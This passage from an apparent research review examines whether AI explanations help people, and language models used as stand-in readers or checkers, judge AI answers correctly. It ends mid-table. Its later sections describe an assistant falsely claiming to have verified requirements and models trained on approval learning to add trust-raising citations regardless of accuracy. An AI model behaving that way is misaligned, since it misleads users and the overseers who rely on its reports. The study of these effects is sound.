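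Knowing more may not have been enough to make participants much more accurate in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. A student's health, absences and study time do not determine whether the student passes, so even an expert with a perfect explanation would make mistakes. The lack of any gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether explanations help on tasks where a careful reader could find the right answer.

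### Feedback

People who are told after each decision whether they were right may learn which explanations to trust. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. Only 10 included such feedback in any condition. When people working with an AI had both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When they had explanations without feedback, they performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than that baseline.

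The analysis cannot show that feedback caused this difference, because none of the studies compared groups with and without feedback. The 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. The published version, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, calls for experiments that vary people's opportunities to learn.

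The newer experiments provide little evidence that feedback makes explanations useful. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, and the rationales still did not improve accuracy. Bansal and colleagues also gave feedback, and people with explanations outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, which counts as a success by the measure in the reanalysis. But people who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanations. Cohen and colleagues, who found a large benefit from explanations, did not report giving any feedback.

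### Few readers and fewer questions

Small experiments can miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. Marusich and colleagues had 80 people per group, which gave them a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.44 standard deviations or larger. Their result rules out a large benefit from the rationales but not a small one. An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people per group to reliably detect the average effect of 0.09 in Haag's analysis.

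The benefit that Cohen and colleagues found was about 1.5 standard deviations, roughly 17 times Haag's average and far outside the range that Schemmer and colleagues expected for a new study. The study had only 20 students per group, so the true benefit may be much smaller, but differences among the students alone would rarely produce such a large gap in accuracy.

The small number of questions is a bigger concern. Every student saw the same four wrong answers, so each of those questions accounts for a quarter of the score for correcting mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT-5's comments on one question happened to make the right option obvious, and the share of students who corrected that mistake rose from 10 to 90 percent. The overall share would rise by 20 points, the entire difference between students who saw the explanations and those who saw only the answers. Recruiting more students to answer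 the same ten questions would not reveal whether this happened. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many more questions that the AI gets wrong.

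## Whether easier checking reduces overreliance

A student can check an argument about an LSAT question against the passage on the screen, but usually can't check a rationale about a stranger's income against anything. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue more generally that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

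Their main example is a maze. Someone who wants to know whether it has a way out may have to search all of it, but if the AI draws a route, they only have to follow the line. The check can be one-sided. If the line crosses a wall, the reader knows the route is wrong but still has to search the maze to find out whether there is a way out.

Highlighted words sometimes make an AI's answer easier to check. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted phrase in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer. But suppose an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, when the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may show exactly what the AI relied on, but the reader still has to read the review to check the answer. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached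 its answer, largely irrelevant to a single decision. For example, a route through a maze is equally easy to check whether or not the AI found its answer that way.

Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results in support of their argument. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in only five cases, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. People with the AI also outperformed both in three of the other 24 cases, but in those three they did so even without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known. They classed Bansal and colleagues' LSAT arguments as unverifiable, although readers had the passage in front of them.

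Fok and Weld also make a testable prediction about a reader who must decide which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They expect a route to the AI's chosen exit to help little, because the reader would still have to find the other two routes, but they expect routes to all three exits to help. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, students were helped by ChatGPT-5's comments on all four LSAT options, which resemble routes to all three exits.

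### Five maze experiments

Even a reader who can check an answer may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time and each correct answer earns 50 cents. Someone who catches and corrects every mistake gains an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per answer, so checking is worthwhile only if they would do the work for less than that. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, the average gain is only 0.2 cents. The gain also shrinks as the AI improves: if the AI is right 99 percent of the time, checking gains an average of 0.5 cents per answer, even when a correct answer earns 50 cents.

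Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account on 731 people using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one correct, and a simulated AI suggested the right one about 80 percent of the time. When the AI explained a wrong suggestion, the route it showed went through a wall.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, and whether the AI drew its route | The drawn route reduced overreliance only on the largest mazes |
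| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Route drawn on the maze or written as directions | Less overreliance with the drawn route |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How clearly the route showed the mistake | Less overreliance when the mistake was clearer |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Size of the maze, and kind of explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations of larger mazes and for drawn routes |

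The written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the drawn route, but they did no better than showing the AI's answer alone. Readers still had to trace each step themselves, so the directions saved them little work. When the route was colored blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero, but the result shows that people can ignore an AI when its mistake is obvious.

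Rejecting more wrong answers is not enough if people also reject more right ones. But on the largest mazes, the drawn route also raised overall accuracy, which suggests that people were not just becoming more suspicious, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

The maze experiments are strong evidence that people check more when checking is easy and worthwhile. They are weaker evidence about ordinary explanations, because the AI's route crossed a wall whenever its answer was wrong, and only then. The chatbot's rationale about ibuprofen and lisinopril contained no such sign, so the man could have read it carefully and still found nothing wrong.

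### Long searches and close calls

In another experiment, explanations helped on easy decisions but not on hard ones, the reverse of the maze result. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights of the words that had most influenced it.

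The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they answered without the AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then:

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The 0.2 is the lowest possible share for the most popular of five answers. If 84 percent of people choose that answer, difficulty is 0.2, and if 52 percent do, it is 0.6. The most popular answer does not have to be correct.

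On the easiest biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people without them. The difference shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted slightly more. This change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118), and it is based on 14 biographies.

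The results of the two experiments can both be right because their tasks were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one clear answer, and a drawn route removes most of the work. A hard biography is as short as an easy one but fits more than one profession. If it describes someone who treats patients and teaches at a medical school, highlighting "patients" shows why the AI chose physician, but not whether professor would have been correct.

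The easy cases also differed in how much an explanation could help. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose small mazes that everyone in a pilot test had solved alone, so drawing the route could help little. On the easy biographies, the AI misled some people even though most could have answered correctly without it. A highlight on an irrelevant word may have reminded them to trust their own reading.

Zhang and colleagues consider their results consistent with Fok and Weld's claim, since people can verify an answer they already know. But if knowing the answer counts as verification, the claim becomes hard to disprove, because any explanation that helps can be called verifiable afterward. The researchers analyzed only the AI's wrong answers, so they can't rule out that the highlights also made people reject more of its right answers on easy biographies.

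### Links, passages and contradictions

Linking to sources is one way to make a factual answer easier to check. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered obscure yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Each person saw some answers alone, some with an explanation by ChatGPT, some with three links, and some with both. The last two columns of the table show discrimination (*d′*) and acceptance threshold (*c*), calculated from the acceptance rates.

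| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of *d′* mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept whatever answer the AI gave. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so greater suspicion of the AI cannot by itself explain the improvement.

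Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. The links were real and relevant, and the researchers warn that fake or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

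People made better decisions, but their beliefs were not better calibrated. On questions the AI got wrong, adding sources to a bare answer raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although more than two-thirds of their final answers were still wrong.

Three of the experiment's 12 explanations for wrong answers also happened to contradict themselves. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the chatbot said yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent.

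A visible contradiction therefore helped people reject wrong answers, though most people still accepted them. This effect comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so nobody knows how many right answers people would have rejected because of a contradiction. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, flawed reasoning did make people reject some correct answers.

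Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with the evidence behind them. Eighty people, in groups of 16, judged whether claims were true. The claims were based on Wikipedia and written to be hard to judge. One group saw ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, another saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had based on those passages, and a third saw both. Another group saw one argument that the claim was true and one that it was false. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right on 78 percent of the claims.

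In the next table, agreeing with GPT-3.5 counts as accepting its answer, even in the groups that did not see its verdict.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
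| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73 percent) as with explanations (74 percent), but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 with explanations. However, on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, readers of its explanations did worse than people with no help.

Adding passages to the explanation raised accuracy on those claims from 35 to 43 percent. Si and colleagues write in their introduction that this significantly reduced overreliance, but the difference was not significant in their own test (p = 0.15). The passages may still have improved discrimination. When people who saw both the passages and the explanation caught a wrong explanation, 63.5 percent of the reasons they gave cited the passages. People who saw only the explanation most often relied on contradictions in it. However, with 16 people per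 group, the differences in *d′* between the four kinds of help could easily be due to chance.

### Arguments on both sides

In the same experiment, showing readers arguments for and against a claim, instead of an ordinary explanation, raised their accuracy from 35 to 56 percent on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent on the claims it got right. Readers clearly became less willing to accept GPT-3.5's answers, but their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones barely changed. Their discrimination score was 0.76 with the arguments and 0.74 with the ordinary explanation.

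One claim shows why readers struggled. It ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins, when he was fifth. GPT-3.5 gave the correct rank when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, repeated the wrong rank and attributed it to Wikipedia. A reader who didn't know the answer could see that the two ranks differed, but had no way to find out which was correct.

Arguments on both sides worked much better in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026). Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law that each post broke. One group worked without AI, another saw a recommended law with a short rationale, and a third saw points for and against several laws, with none recommended. Everyone with AI help handled one post that the AI got right and one that it got wrong.

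When the AI was wrong, people who saw points for and against chose the correct law 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 46.0 percent for people who saw a recommendation. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0 and 86.7 percent, a difference that may be due to chance.

Suspicion alone probably would not produce this result. If people had only become more suspicious, enough to lower their accuracy from 86.7 to 82.0 percent when the AI was right, signal detection theory implies that their accuracy would have risen by about 8 points when it was wrong, but it rose by 28. This estimate assumes that everyone who chose the wrong law had accepted the AI's mistake.

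The design may have worked because readers could compare each point with the post. It helped most when the AI chose a wrong law that was close to the correct one, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. People who saw only a recommendation were already better at noticing the error when the AI suggested an irrelevant law.

The study's accuracy tests compare only the two AI groups, so they don't show whether either kind of help was better than none. The AI also gave weak or placeholder arguments for some of the laws, which left fewer serious options than there might be in practice. People given points for and against took longer (a median of 236 seconds per report when the AI was right, compared with 204), and the reasons they wrote were no better. Sekwenz and colleagues conclude that the design improves people's choices but not necessarily their justifications.

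### Making readers stop and think

A designer can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that do this, such as having people decide before they see the AI's answer or making them wait for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these designs reduced acceptance of both wrong and right answers. People also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

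Asking for a first answer is already standard in reliance experiments, so many other remedies have been tested only in combination with it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, for example, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two LSAT questions and two photographs of jars of beans or sweets to count. After answering alone, everyone saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers tested three changes to the advice: adding a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", highlighting the words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability, and giving the argument without its conclusion, so that people had to work out the answer themselves.

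On the LSAT questions, highlighting the uncertain words and leaving out the conclusion each made people better at resisting wrong advice. Both also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice, though not to a statistically significant degree. On the jars, nothing improved appropriate reliance. Leaving out the final calculation made people resist more bad advice, but it also made them ignore more good advice under the broadest definition of following advice.

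The disclaimer did better on the LSAT questions, where people with it followed more right advice and less wrong advice. Bo and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed ÷ share of wrong advice followed

A higher ratio does not always mean better discrimination. The invented readers Ana and Ben both have a *d′* of 1, but their ratios are 84 ÷ 50 = 1.7 and 50 ÷ 16 = 3.1. The disclaimer passes the stricter test because both shares improved.

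The disclaimer appears with both good and bad advice, so it is still surprising that it would help people tell them apart. It may have prompted them to compare the advice with the LSAT passage, which would also explain why it didn't help with the jars, where most of the contents were hidden. The benefit could also be due to chance, since it appeared on one of two tasks, each with only two questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve accuracy on either. The researchers also expect people to stop noticing such a warning if they see it every day.

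### What suspicion costs

The routes drawn on large mazes, the working links, and the points for and against each law had the best evidence of helping readers tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones. All three gave readers something to compare with the AI's answer. Wikipedia passages may also help, but that experiment was too small to tell. Arguments for and against a factual claim, forced delays, highlighted uncertainty, and omitted conclusions mostly made people more suspicious. The disclaimer needs a test with many more questions.

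Suspicion can still be useful if the AI is often wrong. Compared with an ordinary explanation, Si and colleagues' arguments for and against cost 14 points of accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right and gained 21 when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, the arguments improve overall accuracy when:

21(1 − *a*) > 14*a*

This holds only if the AI is right less than 60 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 was right 78 percent of the time. For the illegal posts, the same calculation gives a limit of about 86 percent. Many AI systems are more accurate than that on the tasks people give them, so a remedy can help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones and still lower the number of correct decisions.

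The balance changes if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time and readers judge its right and wrong answers as accurately as they did in the experiments. Replacing a recommendation with points for and against each law is then worthwhile if missing an AI mistake does more than about 3 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. For arguments about factual claims, it would have to do about 13 times as much harm. A hospital might accept rejecting 13 right answers to catch one mistake about a drug that could kill a patient, but that would be too many for most everyday questions.

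## Whether language models can stand in for human readers

Many experiments with readers are too small to give a clear answer, and larger ones are expensive. Palta and colleagues spent about $1,000 on 3,000 human judgments, or about 33 cents each. A language model that reads an explanation and responds in place of a human participant (a "model reader") costs a fraction of a cent per response. If model readers responded as people do, developers could measure reader outcomes almost as cheaply as they compute text scores.

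In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models as readers to compare explanations of text classifiers, such as a program that guesses people's professions from their biographies. The explanations listed the themes that most influenced the classifier. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a description of the task and, in most cases, examples of the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's answers for new texts. They ran 24,560 versions of this test for about $7.

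Poché and colleagues repeated part of their GPT-4o-mini experiment with two Gemini models, and the same method of finding themes came first with all three. They acknowledge that the ranking might be different with human readers. Explanations made no clear difference when the classes had their real names, apparently because GPT-4o-mini classified the texts itself and ignored the explanations. The explanations helped only after the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". People can also ignore explanations and classify the texts themselves, but a model that knows more than they do can do this more often.

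### Ranking, size of effect and level

How closely a model reader has to match people depends on what the researcher wants to know. A developer choosing between two explanation formats only needs the model reader to rank them as people would. A hospital deciding whether explanations are worth the extra reading time also needs an accurate effect size, since a gain of 10 points may justify the time when a gain of 1 point does not. If the hospital wants to estimate how many of the AI's mistakes its doctors will accept, the model reader has to accept mistakes at the same rate as the doctors.

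Suppose people decide correctly 60 percent of the time without an explanation and 64 percent of the time with one. A model reader that scores 80 and 90 percent matches people only in which condition scores higher. One that scores 80 and 84 percent also matches the size of the effect, but both of its scores are 20 points too high.

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a human study with seven language models. The original study compared two kinds of explanation for an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit or whether a chemical was safe. The researchers made a similar distinction, checking separately whether the models supported the same conclusions as people and whether they gave the same ratings. The models reproduced most of the conclusions, though the results varied between models and depended on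 whether a model could see its earlier answers.

Model readers often get the size of an effect wrong even when they get its direction right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that uses language models as participants in behavioral experiments. In two large comparisons, the effects found with models correlated with the human effects at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, but were larger on average. One of these comparisons, covering 156 experiments, reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, depending on the model, but also found significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. The effect of explanations on people is often close to zero, so model readers could make many useless explanations look helpful.

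### Fourteen models and five human studies

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) focused on ranking. They adapted five published human studies for 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They compared rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table shows the average correlation across the models.

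| What participants did | What the study compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | Five explanations and no explanation | 0.76 |
| Learned a rule from examples and applied it to new cases | Two kinds of explanation and no explanation | 0.71 |
| Judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 | AI advice with highlights, AI advice with similar cases, and no AI | 0.67 |
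| Edited training data to improve a diabetes model | Three dashboards with different information | 0.57 |
| Rated their willingness to follow a plan for getting a loan | Plans that required smaller or larger changes | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65, and every model's average was positive. Unlike the other figures, the loan figure measures how strongly the models preferred plans that required smaller changes. People in the original study had a moderate preference for such plans, so a score of 1 would not have been the closest match.

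Three of the studies compared only three conditions. Half of the six possible rankings of three conditions correlate positively with the human ranking, so a positive correlation is weak evidence. Exact matches are more informative. By this reference's count, the models reproduced the exact human ranking in 18 of 42 attempts, while random guessing would average 7. The models' rankings therefore reflect something about how people respond, but a developer who relied on a single model would have got the order wrong more than half the time.

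Some of these mismatches may be due to noise in the human results. In the rule-learning study, people's average scores were 63.6, 61.4 and 59.0 percent, and a repeat with new participants might have produced a different order. Kenny and colleagues treated the published order as fixed.

Agreement with human readers was poorest on the diabetes task, where Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both had correlations of −0.5. A review of 420 responses found that the models had misread the numbers or rules they were given in 21 percent of them. Those responses were about as likely as the others to improve the diabetes model, so the misreadings don't explain the wrong rankings. The models were also poor stand-ins when the task was to choose professions from biographies. They were so accurate without explanations that explanations could improve their answers only slightly, and Kenny and colleagues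 left that task out of their main results.

More capable models did not rank the explanations better. GPT-5 mini had an overall correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 0.76, compared with 0.61 for Claude 4.8 Opus. The margins of error overlap, so the smaller and older models may not be better. But these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

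Greater knowledge can make a model a worse stand-in for a human reader. The chatbot's answer about ibuprofen convinced the man with the sore knee, but a current language model would probably reject it. A developer who tested the explanation on that model might then conclude that it was harmless.

### When a ranking survives

A model reader can be wrong about every explanation and still rank them correctly. Kenny and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the right order for two explanations, A and B:

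|model's error on A − model's error on B| < |human result for A − human result for B|

Suppose people decide correctly 64 percent of the time with explanation A and 60 percent with explanation B. If a model reader scores 82 percent with A and 79 percent with B, its scores are too high by 18 and 19 points. A still ranks first because these errors differ by 1 point, which is less than the 4-point gap between the human scores. If the model instead scores 82 and 83 percent, its errors are 18 and 23 points. This 5-point difference is larger than the human gap, so B wrongly ranks first.

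The ranking can also be right when the condition fails. For example, a model reader that scores 90 percent with A and 78 percent with B has errors of 26 and 18 points. It correctly ranks A first, but its 12-point effect is three times the human effect.

Even a large error therefore leaves the ranking unchanged if it is the same for both explanations, but a small error that differs between them can reverse it. Hullman and colleagues describe the same problem in a simulation where a model's labels matched people's 90 percent of the time, yet an analysis using those labels gave a result that was off by roughly 30 percent.

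Language models may match human readers less consistently when a few changed words alter a text's meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that human and model responses differed notably after such changes, even with a model trained on the results of psychology experiments. Rewording that keeps the meaning seems to be less of a problem. When Kenny and colleagues replaced a few words in their prompts with near-synonyms, GPT-5 mini's most common answer stayed the same in 148 of 150 cases. A developer who checked only for this stability could still miss a difference that matters to people.

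Kenny and colleagues also compared 26 pairs of conditions and found that more models got the order right when the human difference was larger (a correlation of 0.54). The evidence is limited because more than half of the pairs came from the film study, but the result is what one would expect from the condition. Model readers are therefore most reliable when a small human study would be enough to show the difference, and least reliable for choosing between two good explanations with similar effects.

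### Relying on an answer or looking it up

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Wang and Hu used a study in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI's wording expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. Wang and Hu gave language models the same choice and compared their reliance rates with the human ones for each of the 15 combinations of subject and certainty. The table shows four of these rates for people and two models.

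| Subject and certainty | People relied | Mistral Small relied | Qwen 72B relied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, strong | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Law, strong | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| Mathematics, weak | 14.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Law, weak | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Mistral Small was the most accurate model, but its reliance rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were off by 8.3 points, which is worse than the 4.6 points Wang and Hu estimate for assuming no difference. They estimate that a repeat of the study with new people would be off by about 3.5 points.

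Yet three of the four models in this test had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 with people across the 15 rates, which would look like a success by Kenny and colleagues' standard. The ranking was easy because people relied about 77 points more often on answers worded with strong certainty than on those worded with weak certainty. A rule based on wording alone, regardless of subject, would have had a correlation of 0.94. The two papers are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, since models can detect a very large difference in people's behavior and still be wrong about small ones.

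Their errors also went in both directions, so no single correction would fix them all. Mistral Small understated the 77-point effect of certainty, at about 32 points, while Qwen 72B overstated the difference between mathematics and law for strongly worded answers, at 53 points instead of 7. Asking a model to play different kinds of people did not reliably help. Descriptions of people who varied in their knowledge of trivia and in how often they checked answers lowered one model's average error on the rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but raised its error on differences between subject areas from 10.3 to 17.2.

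Wang and Hu tested older open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so a frontier model might come closer to the human rates. They also had to reconstruct which wording went with which question, and they varied the AI's certainty and subject rather than its explanations. Kenny and colleagues tested newer models on actual explanations but judged the models mainly on ranking. Neither paper shows that a current model can predict how much an explanation will change people's reliance.

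### How models and people react to the same rationales

Palta and colleagues showed 17 language models the same rationales they showed people. The table gives the average change in plausibility ratings on the five-point scale, averaged here across the social and general questions.

| Rationale shown | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | Correct | −0.35 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
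| For the answer | Incorrect | +0.46 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
| Against the answer | Correct | −1.24 | −1.72 | −1.15 |
| Against the answer | Incorrect | −0.47 | −0.75 | −0.46 |
| Both | Correct | −0.70 | −0.57 | −0.34 |
| Both | Incorrect | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.26 |

Palta and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to rationales than people are. The difference is clearest for supporting rationales, which raised the models' average ratings by about 0.6 points and people's by only 0.05. But only the OpenAI models reacted more strongly to opposing rationales than people did, and when readers saw both kinds of rationale, people lowered their ratings of correct answers more than either group of models did.

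GPT-4o wrote all the rationales, so the OpenAI models may have reacted strongly because they favor text from a related model. The experiment can't confirm this, since the two groups of models differ in other ways. If such a preference exists, it could reverse rankings, and a company that used its own model as the reader might overrate explanations written by its models.

How well models match people also depends on the outcome measured. Supporting rationales narrowed the gap between ratings of correct and incorrect answers by 0.81 points for people, 0.70 for the OpenAI models and 0.5 for the others, so a developer would have learned from the models that these rationales make correct and incorrect answers harder to tell apart. If the developer had looked only at the models' ratings of correct answers, they would have got the direction of the effect on people wrong.

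### Correcting model readers with human data

Researchers can use a small human study to correct the results of a large one with model readers. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. In its simplest form:

corrected result = model average over all cases + average of (human − model) over the cases both judged

Suppose a model reader judges 5,000 AI answers with explanations and accepts 80 percent of them. People also judge 200 of those answers, chosen at random. On these 200, people accept 65 percent and the model accepts 78 percent, so the model's rate is 13 points too high. The corrected acceptance rate for all 5,000 is 80 − 13 = 67 percent. If researchers make this correction separately for each explanation format, differences in the model's error between formats no longer bias the comparison.

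This method still requires people, and it saves money only if the model's errors are fairly consistent. If the model is 40 points too high on some answers and 20 points too low on others, 200 human judgments give only a rough estimate of the average error, and adding more model judgments won't improve it. Hullman and colleagues warn that the savings may be modest because human responses also vary a great deal.

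A developer with many candidate explanations can use model readers for the less demanding task of choosing which ones to test on people. Kenny and colleagues recommend this, ideally with several models and different kinds of explanations. The main risk is dropping an explanation that would have helped people because it did not help the models.

### Models that check other models

Sometimes a language model is the intended reader. Companies increasingly have one model check another's work because people cannot keep up with the volume. In that case, whether explanations improve the checker's decisions matters more than how closely it resembles a person.

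In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations and analyzed 4,551 judgments. In one case, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The model saw four restaurants, excerpts from reviews, and a recommendation that either met all the requirements or violated one. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked each requirement. In the most elaborate accounts, the assistant also made a specific claim to have verified one requirement, which was false when the recommendation was wrong.

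The accounts did not fool the checkers, which rejected an average of 99.3 percent of wrong recommendations without an account and 100 percent with the most elaborate one. But longer accounts led some checkers to reject more right recommendations. The table shows how often each checker rejected right recommendations without an account and with the most elaborate one.

| Model | Reviews without restaurant names | Reviews with restaurant names |
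|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | Little change |

When the reviews did not name the restaurants, caution was partly reasonable. A complaint about an $80 meal could have concerned any of the four, and about 60 percent of the reasons given for rejecting a right recommendation involved this kind of ambiguity. Adding the names eliminated that reason and greatly reduced false rejections. Even then, the three open models rejected more right recommendations when the account was longer, often because no review confirmed that a requirement was met.

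In a signal detection analysis across all five models, with unnamed reviews, discrimination stayed roughly the same (*d′* went from 2.42 to 2.68), but the models became much less willing to accept a recommendation (*c* rose from 0.94 to 1.58, with the same sign convention as for human readers). Accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, which could easily be mistaken for a loss of ability.

Palod and colleagues found nearly the opposite in people, who accepted more right answers when they saw a reasoning trace. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, and no people judged the restaurant recommendations. Still, a developer who used Qwen3-Next-80B to choose an explanation format for human readers could easily reject a format that would help those readers.

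The review that revealed the mistake was also always on the screen, which made mistakes easy to catch. A checker might do much worse with an explanation like the chatbot's, where the reader sees nothing that contradicts the claim about ibuprofen.

Even with this advantage, detailed accounts were rarely worth including. With unnamed reviews, Chen and colleagues calculate that a detailed account is worth including only if accepting a wrong recommendation is about 15 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Asking the checker how sure it is would not always reveal wrong rejections. Qwen3-Next-80B's reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

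## What happens when explanations are trained on readers' reactions

A measure that works well for comparing explanations can stop working once a developer trains a model to score highly on it. Suppose an AI's answers are right 80 percent of the time when the explanation cites a source and 60 percent of the time when it doesn't. Readers then have good reason to trust the answers with citations more. But if a developer rewards the model for explanations that readers trust, it may learn to add a citation to every answer. The answers would be no more accurate, but citations would no longer help readers tell which ones are more likely to be right, and readers would be too confident in many wrong answers. Training tries a vast number of texts and keeps whatever raises the score, so it can find weaknesses in the measure that hardly matter when researchers only compare existing explanations.

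### Approval and accurate belief

Most chatbots have been trained on people's reactions to their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The model therefore learns to write what people approve of, which may not be true. The ratings can also be very noisy. In a dataset called PRISM, identical content received ratings across the entire scale, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

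A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of reward matters. An AI is right 60 percent of the time, and its developer can train it toward one of two policies, or ways of responding. Policy A always leaves the reader 90 percent confident in the answer. Policy B leaves the reader 90 percent confident when the answer is right and 30 percent confident when it is wrong.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
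|---|---|---|
| Confidence in right answers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
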